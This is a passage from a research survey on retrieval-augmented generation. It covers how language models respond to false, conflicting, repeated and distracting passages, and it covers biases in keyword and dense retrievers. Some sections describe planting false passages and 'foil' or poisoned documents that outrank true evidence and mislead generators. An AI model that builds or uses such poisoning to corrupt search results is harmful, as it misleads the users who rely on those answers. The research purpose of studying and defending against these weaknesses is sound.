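| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |

Verify made every model worse with both kinds of passage. With false passages, most of the newly adopted answers from o4-mini and GPT-5.1 replaced correct ones. With true passages, the same two models lost correct answers mostly by abstaining. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 accepted the false passage but declined to answer from the true one.

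The wording of the Verify prompt helps explain the first failure. A fluent, relevant and consistent falsehood passes every check it lists, and no step compares the passage with what the model already knows. Verify also gives the passage priority, and this can have the opposite effect to the checks. To separate the two, Lai and Huang added a prompt that gives the passage priority without any check, and tested it on 902 questions about later events. This prompt raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, and Verify lowered it only to 95.6%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the priority-only prompt raised adoption from 90.7% to 96.7%, but Verify lowered it to 79.2%, so the checks more than offset the priority rule. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison separates the two effects only approximately.

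Without a passage, the models correctly answered at most 10% of the questions about these later events. They mostly had no knowledge that could contradict the passage, so high adoption here isn't necessarily a fault. The adoption rates for earlier events are more troubling, although they too include many questions that the models could not answer. Misleading rates leave those questions out, so the two measures are not comparable.

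A different prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first, worked much better. On the earlier events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, depending on the model, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point from Baseline. On the later events, which o4-mini knew little about, the model still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

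### Passages that disagree with one another

A swapped passage often appears alongside others that contain the correct answer, so the generator has to choose between them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this choice with contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 one web paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and told them to use only that text. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings, counting both orders of presentation, in which the model's answer agrees with it.

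They then edited the "yes" paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had little effect or lowered the win rate. Adding a first line that repeated the question in full and identified it as the text's topic raised the win rate substantially. They also added "Thanks for reading!" to the end as a placebo edit.

Repeating the question adds its words to the paragraph, but it also states the topic and moves the paragraph's embedding closer to the question's, so the experiment can't show which of these changes persuaded the models. Keyword stuffing comes closest to changing only the words, but it too can raise embedding similarity. Wan and colleagues also correlated the unedited paragraphs' win rates with two measures of relevance. Embedding similarity to the question strongly predicted win rate for every model except GPT-4, and the longest run of words shared with the question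 was a weaker predictor. Paragraphs that score high on one measure will often score high on the other, so separate correlations can't show which property influenced the models either.

### Repetition with and without a conflict

Retrieved passages often repeat one another, and a false claim copied across many websites can fill most of a prompt. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether repetition persuades a model more than independent support does. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web paragraphs. On 200 questions, four models received a growing set of paragraphs that opposed their initial answer. The paragraphs either all came from different documents or were all paraphrases of one document.

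The models changed their answer on 63% to 68% of the questions with distinct documents and on 70% to 77% with paraphrases. When an answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard before.

The higher total may have less interesting explanations. The dataset has fewer than five paragraphs per side for the average question, while a language model can write as many paraphrases as the experiment needs. Some distinct documents were also poor arguments. In a published sample, one "no" paragraph on whether diamond mining helps local economies is a bibliography entry. A paraphrase by GPT-4o may also state its position more clearly than text scraped from a web page. When the prompt already contained one paragraph for each side,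 repetition had less influence, and Llama 3.1 70B responded more to distinct documents.

Repetition barely affects accuracy when there is no conflict. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) used 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the generators could not rely on memorized answers (closed-book accuracy was 2% to 4%). Each question came with documents in five genres: news, blogs, social media, corporate texts and encyclopedia entries. A strong model had confirmed that each original document supported the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

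| Documents in the prompt | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One original | 68.9 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 53.2 |
| One paraphrase | 66.7 | 66.9 | 64.8 | 49.9 |
| Five identical copies | 68.2 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| Five paraphrases | 67.7 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 56.7 |
| Five genres | 80.1 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 77.2 |

Five copies or five paraphrases of a document gave about the same accuracy as one original, while documents in five genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points. The gain did not depend on the documents stating the answer in its expected wording. On 252 questions where they never did, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with documents in five genres.

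Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the documents, but every set of five genres includes an encyclopedia entry, and those were the easiest to read. With a single encyclopedia entry, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% and Gemma 82.4% on a somewhat larger set of questions, close to or above their scores with all five genres. Most of the gain for these models may therefore come from including one clear document. Testing this would require five different encyclopedia entries, or five genres that don't include an encyclopedia entry.

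A single paraphrase scored 2 to 6 points below the original, a larger loss than three of the four generators showed with paraphrased Wikipedia pages. Some paraphrases may have dropped needed details, and the generators here had no memory or second source to make up for them. The study did not check each paraphrase for the answer. Lost details would also explain why five paraphrases recovered most of the loss, since a fact missing from one may survive in another.

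Naphade's result is compatible with this one, because repetition may help overturn an opinion without helping a model find an uncontested fact. Neither experiment measured how many words the passages share with the question, or varied shared words and semantic relevance independently. Wan and colleagues' edits also changed more than one thing at once, so it remains unclear whether a false passage gains influence by matching the question's words or by being about the same topic.

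### Fidelity and correctness

Researchers disagree about whether a generator should repeat the answer planted in a swapped passage, so the same result can count as good or bad. A generator that always repeats the planted answer has a memorization ratio of 0, the best possible score by Longpre and colleagues' standard, and a misleading rate of 100%, the worst possible score in RAG-Stress.

Longpre and colleagues hold that the model should ideally prefer the substituted answer, a view usually called faithfulness or fidelity. They reason that facts change after training, and that a system that overrides its documents can't be updated by changing them and gives answers that are harder to trace to a source. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) applies the same view to missing answers. The model should abstain when the passage is insufficient, and a correct answer without support is a possible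 sign that it relied on memory.

The other view is that the model should give the true answer, whatever the passage contains. Hong and colleagues want the model to recognise false documents and answer correctly anyway, and Lai and Huang keep the factual answer as the standard even when their prompt gives the passage priority. RARE's scoring rule is also closer to this view, because it requires a correct answer from memory when the passage lacks one. The case for correctness is strongest when anyone can write the documents. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, cite the search engine that in 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, faithfully repeating a joke from a forum.

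In some of these cases, the user's request determines whether the model should follow the passage. Someone who asks what a contract or a novel says wants the answer to match the text, even if the text is wrong about the world. *When Context Misleads* (2026) scores answers by agreement with the passage if the user explicitly asks the model to follow it, and by agreement with the facts otherwise. By that standard, a model that adopts the planted answer under RAG-Stress's Strict prompt has followed its instructions, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt or let the false document into the collection.

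Most users give no such instruction, and the best policy then depends on how reliable the passages are. Pham and Tran show this with a simple model. A system scores +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let π be the probability that the answer in the passage is right. If a system's method is fixed in advance, its expected score is

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

where S(1) is its score on right passages and S(0) its score on wrong ones. This is a straight line in π. A method that follows passages has a steep line, and one that trusts memory has a flatter line, so which is better depends on where they cross.

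One experiment used structured facts from a knowledge graph instead of ordinary passages, and kept each question the same while making its facts right or wrong. With a Qwen 3.5 model, and scores multiplied by 100, methods that follow the context scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, which draws on the model's own knowledge first, scored 40 when the context was right and −8 when it was wrong. If 70 and −65 are taken as typical scores for the first group, following the passages beats Astute RAG only when π, the share of passages that are right, is above about 0.66. Below 0.48, following them does worse than refusing every question.

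AdaCAD gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions, but the size of that change doesn't show whether the context or the model's memory is right. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from memory, the model gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

Pham and Tran's own system generates statements from the model's memory, estimates how reliable each one is, and weighs them against the context using a value of π supplied by the operator. Given the true value, it was never significantly worse than the best existing method at any mixture of right and wrong contexts, and was up to 26 points better. In practice, an operator would have to estimate π, which could differ greatly between a company's audited accounts and a web search. The system's advantage also disappears on questions the model can't answer from memory, because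 it then has nothing to weigh against the context.

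## Studies of retrieved passages that look relevant but lack the answer

Almost every search returns distractors, whereas few collections contain planted falsehoods. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse that retrieves a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. Studies of distractors use such passages unedited. The text is therefore natural, unlike a passage with the answer cut out, but the experimenter doesn't control how one passage differs from another.

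### Finding distractors

To select distractors, experimenters use a retriever to rank a collection of passages for each question, remove every passage that contains the known answer, and keep the highest-ranked passages that remain. Cuconasu and colleagues did this with real Google queries and 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each.

The filter that takes the least compute is string matching, which removes passages containing the answer string. If the answer is "Bill Clinton", it wrongly keeps a passage that answers the question but names William Jefferson Clinton. It also discards real distractors that contain the string. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) has a separate label for such distractors, which contain the answer but do not express the relation the question asks about.

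Annotators label only a fraction of the passages that answer a question, so relevance labels can't replace a filter. For *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a Chinese web-search benchmark, people checked the top results of five retrieval systems and found at least one unlabelled relevant passage for 71.53% of the queries. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-4o reread passages marked as non-answers in retriever training data. For Natural Questions, 19,199 of 58,568 questions (33%) had at least one such passage that was relevant. Filtering out passages that contain the answer string should remove some of these mislabelled passages from a set of distractors.

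An answer hidden in a distractor should make distractors look less harmful, because it gives the generator a second chance to answer correctly. But if the scorer also matches strings, a generator that copies "William Jefferson Clinton" from the distractor is marked wrong, and the distractor appears to have misled it. Such scoring errors are common; Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found in *The First Drop of Ink* that string matching rejected correct replies to 36 of 200 HotpotQA questions.

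Later studies filter by meaning as well. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) also removed passages that an entailment model classified as entailing the answer. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove passages that contained the answer in any form, including paraphrases.

### One distractor and many

Cuconasu and colleagues tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, giving them the gold passage and a growing number of distractors. They report that a single distractor lowered accuracy by up to 25%, and many distractors by up to 67%, relative to the score with the gold passage alone. They also ran the experiment with random Wikipedia passages unrelated to the question. The table gives Llama 2 7B's accuracy in percent.

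| Passages added to the gold one | Distractors, gold next to question | Random, gold next to question | Distractors, gold in middle | Random, gold in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | – | – |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 | 21.8 | 36.8 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 | 18.0 | 29.8 |

The random passages serve as a control because they add the same amount of text without resembling the question. One distractor lowered Llama 2's score by 13.6 points and one random passage lowered it by 7.8, so only 5.8 points of the loss come from what distinguishes a distractor from a random passage. For the other three models, a distractor next to the gold passage lowered the score by 3 to 5 points more than a random passage did.

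The 67% figure needs the same correction. It comes from placing the gold passage in the middle of eighteen distractors, which lowered Llama 2's score by 38 points, but eighteen random passages in the same arrangement lowered it by 27. When the gold passage was next to the question, the score fell by 19 points with eighteen distractors and barely fell with eighteen random passages.

Distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained to reject passages that look relevant but lack the answer, still lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7% with one passage and 36.3% with four. These scores were slightly below those with the original retriever's distractors.

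Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer, so Gao and colleagues held the length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of distractors. The rest of the prompt was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler text ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."). The first few distractors caused most of the drop in performance. In one test on Natural Questions with filler, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline.

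They explain this with the attention mechanism, which divides a fixed amount of weight among all the tokens in the prompt. If p is the share of distractors, the gold passage receives roughly

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the weight that filler would attract if it filled the whole context, b is the same for distractors, and c covers the instructions and question, all relative to the gold passage. The curve falls steeply at first when b is much larger than a. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that locate information, a distractor token attracted about 340 times as much weight as a filler token. At that ratio, distractors that make up 10% of the text take 97% of the weight that goes to text other than the gold passage and the instructions. The comparison is with meaningless repeated sentences, so the ratio for ordinary irrelevant text is probably much lower.

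When Gao and colleagues shortened a long prompt from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, removing distractors helped no more than removing the random passages. The results differed only near 27,000 tokens, when the first method had removed almost all the distractors and the second had left almost only distractors.

### The benefit of random passages

*The Power of Noise* is named for its surprising finding that adding random passages can improve a model's accuracy. With the gold passage next to the question, adding fourteen random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%, and adding four raised MPT's from 21.5% to 29.3%. Adding random passages to ordinary search results raised Llama 2's accuracy by up to about 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 35%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model's attention can collapse onto too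 few tokens, and that the extra text prevents this.

A score of 21.5% with only the gold passage in the prompt suggests a simpler problem. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both the distractor losses and the random-passage gains, then examined how the models failed. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, told the model to reply "NO-RES" if the documents lacked the answer, and omitted the chat format used to train some of the models. The software cut off every reply at 15 tokens. The study added the chat format, raised the cutoff to 100 tokens, and removed the length and "NO-RES" instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

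| Model | Original settings, gold only | Original settings, 14 random added | Revised settings, gold only | Revised settings, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the original settings, 73.6% of Llama 3's replies were placeholders, such as a blank line followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Adding random passages happened to make these less common, which raised its score by 53 points. With the revised settings, random passages slightly lowered every model's score.

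The gain was therefore mostly, and perhaps entirely, a side effect of the prompt and the cut-off. However, Qwen2.5's score still rose slightly, from 76.1% to 78.4%, with fourteen random passages under another prompt, which told the model to say when it was unsure. The revised tests left out MPT, whose gain had been the largest with a gold passage, and did not repeat the experiment on ordinary search results. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) reported average gains of 3.32% and 1.65% for two models from a type of noise that this replication did not test.

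The faulty settings could also have distorted the losses caused by distractors, since Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced those losses only under the original prompt. Other experiments with newer models provide better evidence of these losses.

### Scoring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label of "distractor" with a score. They show a model one passage p that lacks the answer to question q, tell it to abstain if the passage does not contain the answer, and compute

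D(q, p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

which is the probability that the model does not abstain. The score takes little computing power, because the model has to process the prompt but does not have to write a reply.

A model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also scores close to 1, so a high score doesn't mean that the reply is wrong. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for the same question about equally, so the ranking of those passages would still hold. That is reasonable, but the argument doesn't cover comparisons between questions, and their next experiment uses the same cut-offs for all questions (above 0.8 for a "hard" distractor, below 0.2 for a "weak" one).

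The ranking of passages from most to least distracting was largely the same across seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, but the distraction score of a given passage varied much more. One passage suggested, with several disclaimers, that a Willie Nelson song had first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its score was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. A passage can therefore distract one model strongly and another only weakly, even if it ranks as the most distracting in the set for both.

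The scores also predicted accuracy loss when the prompt included the gold passage. The table gives each model's accuracy on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, in percent, and the points it lost when a distractor was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Accuracy, gold only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
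| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered scores by roughly 6 to 11 points, which was 5 to 8 points more than a weak one. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell the least, but the drop was still substantial. Replies were scored by whether they contained the answer string, so some of the drop could come from correct replies that were phrased differently, though it is hard to see why a hard distractor would change the phrasing much more often than a weak one.

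Amiraz and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on prompts full of hard distractors. This raised its accuracy on Natural Questions prompts without a relevant passage from 12.8% to 32.0%, while training on ordinary search results raised it to 21.0%. On prompts with a relevant passage, accuracy was slightly lower after training with hard distractors than with ordinary search results (59.8% against 62.4%).

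Better retrieval brings more distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues found that passages without the answer were more distracting the higher they ranked, and that re-ranking made the top ones more distracting still. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that embedding-based retrievers placed at least one hard distractor in the top ten for over 60% of questions. They conclude that retrieval lowers accuracy on more than 60% of questions, but this doesn't follow, because a distractor can be present without changing the answer. Better retrieval still improved overall accuracy in the same experiments, where Qwen2.5 7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly from the top five keyword results and 68.5% from the top five re-ranked embedding results.

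### Conflicting, adversarial and negated passages

A distracting passage may give a wrong answer, deny the right one or discuss something similar, and retrieval scores do not distinguish between these. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) had a language model write a passage of each kind. If the question is which building is the tallest in the world, a conflicting passage gives Taipei 101 instead of the Burj Khalifa. It resembles an answer-swapped passage, but the text around the answer is also new. A negated passage says that the Burj Khalifa is *not* the tallest. An adversarial passage changes both the subject and the facts, so it neither contains the right answer nor contradicts it. It is the closest of the three to an ordinary distractor.

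Won and colleagues started with sets of documents that contained the answer, changed one document at a time, and tested a model that had no special training. Accuracy is in percent.

| Dataset | Questions | Original set | Conflicting | Adversarial | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-wiki | 327 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.0 | 54.7 |
| WebQ | 264 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 46.2 |
| MedQA | 57 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 49.1 |
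| NQ-google | 30 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| RealtimeQA | 25 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 48.0 |

Across all 703 questions, conflicting passages lowered accuracy by 6.8 points and adversarial ones by 3.4, while negated passages raised it by 21.5. The results for individual datasets are much less certain, especially for the two smallest, where one question changes accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

Won and colleagues attribute the gain from negated passages to models relying on shared words and memory and ignoring the "not". That is plausible, but each passage also gives the model another mention of the correct answer. A model that replies "Burj Khalifa" after reading that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building is marked correct, however it reached that answer. A string filter that removes passages containing the answer would exclude every negated passage, so studies that select distractors this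 way never test them.

The original scores are very low for document sets that contain the answer, which suggests that the model had trouble with the task or the scoring even before any document changed. The adversarial passages may also be less of a threat in practice than the conflicting ones. When Won and colleagues mixed the new passages into the retrieved ones for NQ-wiki and re-ranked all eight, the adversarial passages had an average rank of 5.7, compared with 3.0 for the conflicting ones.

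### High robustness on ordinary search results

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found much greater robustness. All eleven models they tested scored above 80% on three measures of robustness, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. The models answered 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, with the top 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages from a keyword search or an embedding search. The researchers did not sort the passages by whether they contained the answer.

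The measures account for much of the contrast with the distractor studies. Let f(q, k, o) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly from k passages in order o, and 0 otherwise, with f(q, 0) for the closed-book answer. The no-degradation rate is

NDR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)]

over all N combinations of question, number of passages and order. Size robustness is the share of cases in which a reply is at least as good as the replies from every smaller number of passages. Order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of f over three orders of the same passages.

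A model that gets a question wrong every time receives full marks for it on all three measures. If c is closed-book accuracy and m is the share of those correct answers that retrieval spoils, then

NDR = 1 − cm

so a model that knows half of the answers and has a rate of 86% has lost 28% of what it knew. Cao and colleagues point out that larger models have more to lose, which helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B was more robust than the 70-billion-parameter version.

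The baselines also differ. Amiraz and colleagues compare a gold passage with a gold passage plus a distractor, while Cao and colleagues compare no passages with a whole page of search results, many of which contain the answer. In the second comparison, the model can perform better than it does without passages even if distractors hurt its performance considerably.

The damage does show up in individual questions. Mistral Large answered about 14% of the questions worse with retrieval than without it, and its overall accuracy was also lower with retrieval. If retrieval had never spoiled a correct closed-book answer, Mistral Large and o3-mini would each have been about 12 points more accurate. These losses come from all problems with retrieved text, including long prompts, so they are not a direct estimate of the harm from distractors. But both the losses and the high robustness scores are consistent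 with a loss of 6 to 11 points from one hard distractor.

### Similarity and everything that comes with it

Passages selected by a retriever are the kind a generator will face in use. Experiments with them support the practical conclusion that highly ranked passages without the answer do more harm than random ones, but they are much weaker evidence about why. A highly ranked passage tends to share more words with the question, but it is also more likely to be about the same subject, mention the same people and contain something that could pass for the answer. Passages can also differ in length, although Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) and Gao and colleagues kept theirs roughly equal.

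Changing the retriever does not separate lexical overlap from topical similarity. Gao and colleagues chose their distractors with BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question, but passages that share many of those words are usually about the same subject. Embedding retrievers rank passages by similarity of meaning, but texts with similar meanings usually share words.

Some evidence suggests that whether a passage contains a plausible wrong answer matters more than its subject. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several types of distractor. Passages that hedged a wrong answer with words such as "may have been" were the most distracting on average, and those that only discussed a related topic were the least. The score is biased towards this result, though, because a passage with a candidate answer gives the model something to reply with instead of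 abstaining. *Sieve and Sage* does not depend on that score, and it found a larger loss from conflicting passages than from adversarial ones. This supports the same conclusion, but the two types also differ in subject.

In the Northfield example, "Northfield reported net income of $41 million in 2023" and "Northfield publishes its net income in March" each contain four of the question's seven words, and both are about the company's income. Only the first contains a figure that a careless reader could mistake for the 2024 result. If the first did more harm, word overlap could not explain the difference. A large enough collection would contain many such pairs, so an experimenter could match distractors on word overlap and subject, then compare their effects without editing any text.

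## Tests of how wording and answers affect which passages are retrieved

Ross and colleagues found that paraphrasing a page barely changed how well three of their four generators used it, but they paraphrased the pages after retrieval. In a working system, a reworded passage first has to outrank other passages in the collection to be retrieved. If it doesn't, the generator may answer wrongly even though it could have used the passage.

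### One changed phrase under two kinds of search

BM25, the keyword-ranking formula, adds up a score for each question word that a passage contains:

score(Q, P) = Σ IDF(t) · tf(k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁(1 − b + b|P|/L))

The sum runs over the question words t. The term tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |P| is the passage's length, L is the average passage length in the collection, and k₁ and b are constants. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words, roughly ln(N/n) when n of the N passages contain the word. If each shared word occurs once and every passage has average length, the fraction equals 1 and the score is the sum of the shared words' weights.

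Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, of which 100 contain "Northfield", 2,000 "net", 2,000 "income", 5,000 "2024" and all of them "in". The weights are then 4.6, 1.6, 1.6, 0.7 and 0. For the question "What was Northfield's net income in 2024?", BM25 gives these scores:

| Passage | BM25 score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield reported net income of $48 million in 2024 | 8.5 | present |
| Northfield reported net income of $84 million in 2024 | 8.5 | wrong |
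| Northfield publishes its net income in March | 7.8 | absent |
| In 2024 Northfield's profit after tax came to $48 million | 5.3 | present |
| Northfield opened two plants in 2024 and hired 300 people | 5.3 | absent |

Replacing "net income" with "profit after tax" lowers the passage's score by 3.2 points. The passage then ranks below a sentence about the publication date and ties with one about factories. Changing $48 million to $84 million doesn't affect the score, because neither figure is in the question.

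Dense retrieval compares vectors and doesn't score each word separately, so any change to the text can move the whole vector. The change to "profit after tax" may move it only slightly. The swapped figure can also move it, and the direction can't be predicted from word counts.

### How much rewording costs

*FormBench* (2026), a search benchmark built on patents, tested how wording affects retrieval by rewording the questions and leaving the passages unchanged. GPT-4o rewrote 1,500 questions over up to three rounds, which lowered the weighted share of question words found in the right passage from 0.687 to 0.264. BM25's score fell by 77%, while the scores of six neural retrievers fell by 43% to 52%. Nobody has checked whether the rewritten questions kept their meaning, so some of the loss may come from questions that became vaguer.

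Wu (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested whether embedding models score the correct completion of a query above incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the correct completions to remove words they shared with the query. More than two-thirds of the previously correct choices became wrong, and accuracy fell to about a third of its original level. The test is harsh because it removes word matches only from the correct completions.

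BM25 can outperform dense retrieval even when the wording changes. On paraphrased questions about business documents, *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports combined scores of 63.9% and 60.1% for BM25 in two tests, against 51.8% and 49.9% for dense retrieval. The paper attributes this to exact terms in the questions that survive paraphrasing, and to distractors that are close to the question in meaning but factually wrong. A company name or product code could easily be such a term. In the Northfield example, the name alone supplies 4.6 of the reworded passage's 5.3 points.

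### Pairs of documents that differ in one property

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested several properties besides wording. They started from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with facts that people labelled as triplets like those in RARE, and used a template to turn each triplet into a question. Each article they used had one evidence sentence, which named both the question's subject and its answer. They built pairs of documents for 250 questions per test by moving that sentence, replacing it or adding text around it.

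| Property | One document | The other document |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | names the subject as the question does ("Seyhun") | uses a variant of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Brevity | evidence sentence alone | evidence sentence and other sentences from the article |
| Position | evidence sentence at the start | evidence sentence at the end |
| Repetition | evidence and two more sentences naming the subject | evidence and two sentences that don't name it |
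| Answer presence | evidence sentence at the start | another sentence about the subject at the start, without the answer |

In the first four rows both documents contain the answer, so an ideal retriever would score them about equally. The retrievers favoured the document in the left column. Fayyaz and colleagues measured this with a paired t-statistic,

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference between the two documents' scores, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is 250. For literal match, t was 14.4 for Contriever (the version trained on labelled search data) and 16.6 for Dragon+.

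These t values are large partly because t grows with the number of pairs. Dividing them by √250 gives an average preference of 0.9 to 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the document with the matching name scores higher about 82% to 85% of the time. Name length doesn't explain this preference, because the document with the long form scored higher when the question used the long form.

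Brevity, literal match and position had the strongest effects on the score. The presence of the answer usually raised it too, but often by less, and the version of Contriever trained without labelled data tended to score the document without the answer higher. Where the score did rise, the increase may overstate the answer's own effect, because replacing the whole evidence sentence removes more than the answer. For the question about Leonessa's sister city, the first document says that the town is "twinned with" Gonesse and the second describes where Leonessa is, so the words "twinned with" could raise the first document's score whichever town followed them.

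An effect that is strong in a controlled pair can still be a rare cause of retrieval failure. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 actual retrieval errors and linked 33 to long documents, 11 to literal matching and only 2 to position (an error could have several causes). Training can also change where in a document evidence scores highest. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tested the same evidence at ten places in a document. Models trained on evidence at the start scored it highest there, those trained on evidence at the end scored it highest near the end, and those trained on evenly spread evidence scored it much more evenly across positions.

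### The foil test

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these properties in a foil, a short document that gives the subject's name twice and adds one sentence about the subject, but doesn't contain the answer. For the question of who publishes *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil gives the title twice, followed by a sentence about the game's mixed reviews. The competing document contains the answer, Ubisoft, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria.

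The eight retrievers gave the document containing the answer a higher score in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs. The best two were ColBERT v2, which compares the question and document token by token, and the much larger ReasonIR-8B.

These figures describe a worst case. Few real documents put a sentence about a video game in a description of a Nigerian town, and foils this well made are just as unusual unless someone is trying to manipulate the search. Dragon+ chose the right document in 1.2% of the foil pairs, but in an ordinary search over 105,925 documents from the same source, it ranked the right one in the top ten for 63% of questions.

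To test how this preference affects answers, Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini one document at a time. With the evidence document, the models answered 93.6% and 88.0% of the questions correctly. With the foil, accuracy fell to slightly below the closed-book level, because the models sometimes replied that the document lacked the information. A third version added a false evidence sentence to the foil, for example one naming Electronic Arts as the publisher, and lowered accuracy by 34% compared with no document. Five of the six retrievers scored this poisoned version above the evidence every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of cases. The models never received both documents together, so the experiment measures the harm when a bad document replaces the good one. A system that retrieves ten passages may often include both.

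### Rewriting the question as a remedy

Many RAG systems rewrite the user's question before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five ways of doing this reduce the biases. It used six retrievers and, for each of four properties, 200 of Fayyaz and colleagues' pairs. The simplest method has a language model rephrase the question. HyDE has the model write a passage that might answer the question, then searches with that passage's vector. Query2Doc puts the original question in front of the invented passage. The other two methods first train the model on the article that the test pair came from.

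The table gives the average size of t over the 24 combinations of retriever and property, the number of combinations with a significant bias, and the percentage of foil pairs in which the document with the answer scored higher.

| Search text | Average t | Significant biases | Foil, RetroMAE | Foil, Contriever | Foil, COCO-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 21 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
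| Rephrased question | 4.02 | 13 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 18.0 |
| HyDE, trained on the article | 6.78 | 19 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| Query2Doc, trained on the article | 6.07 | 17 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 19.2 |

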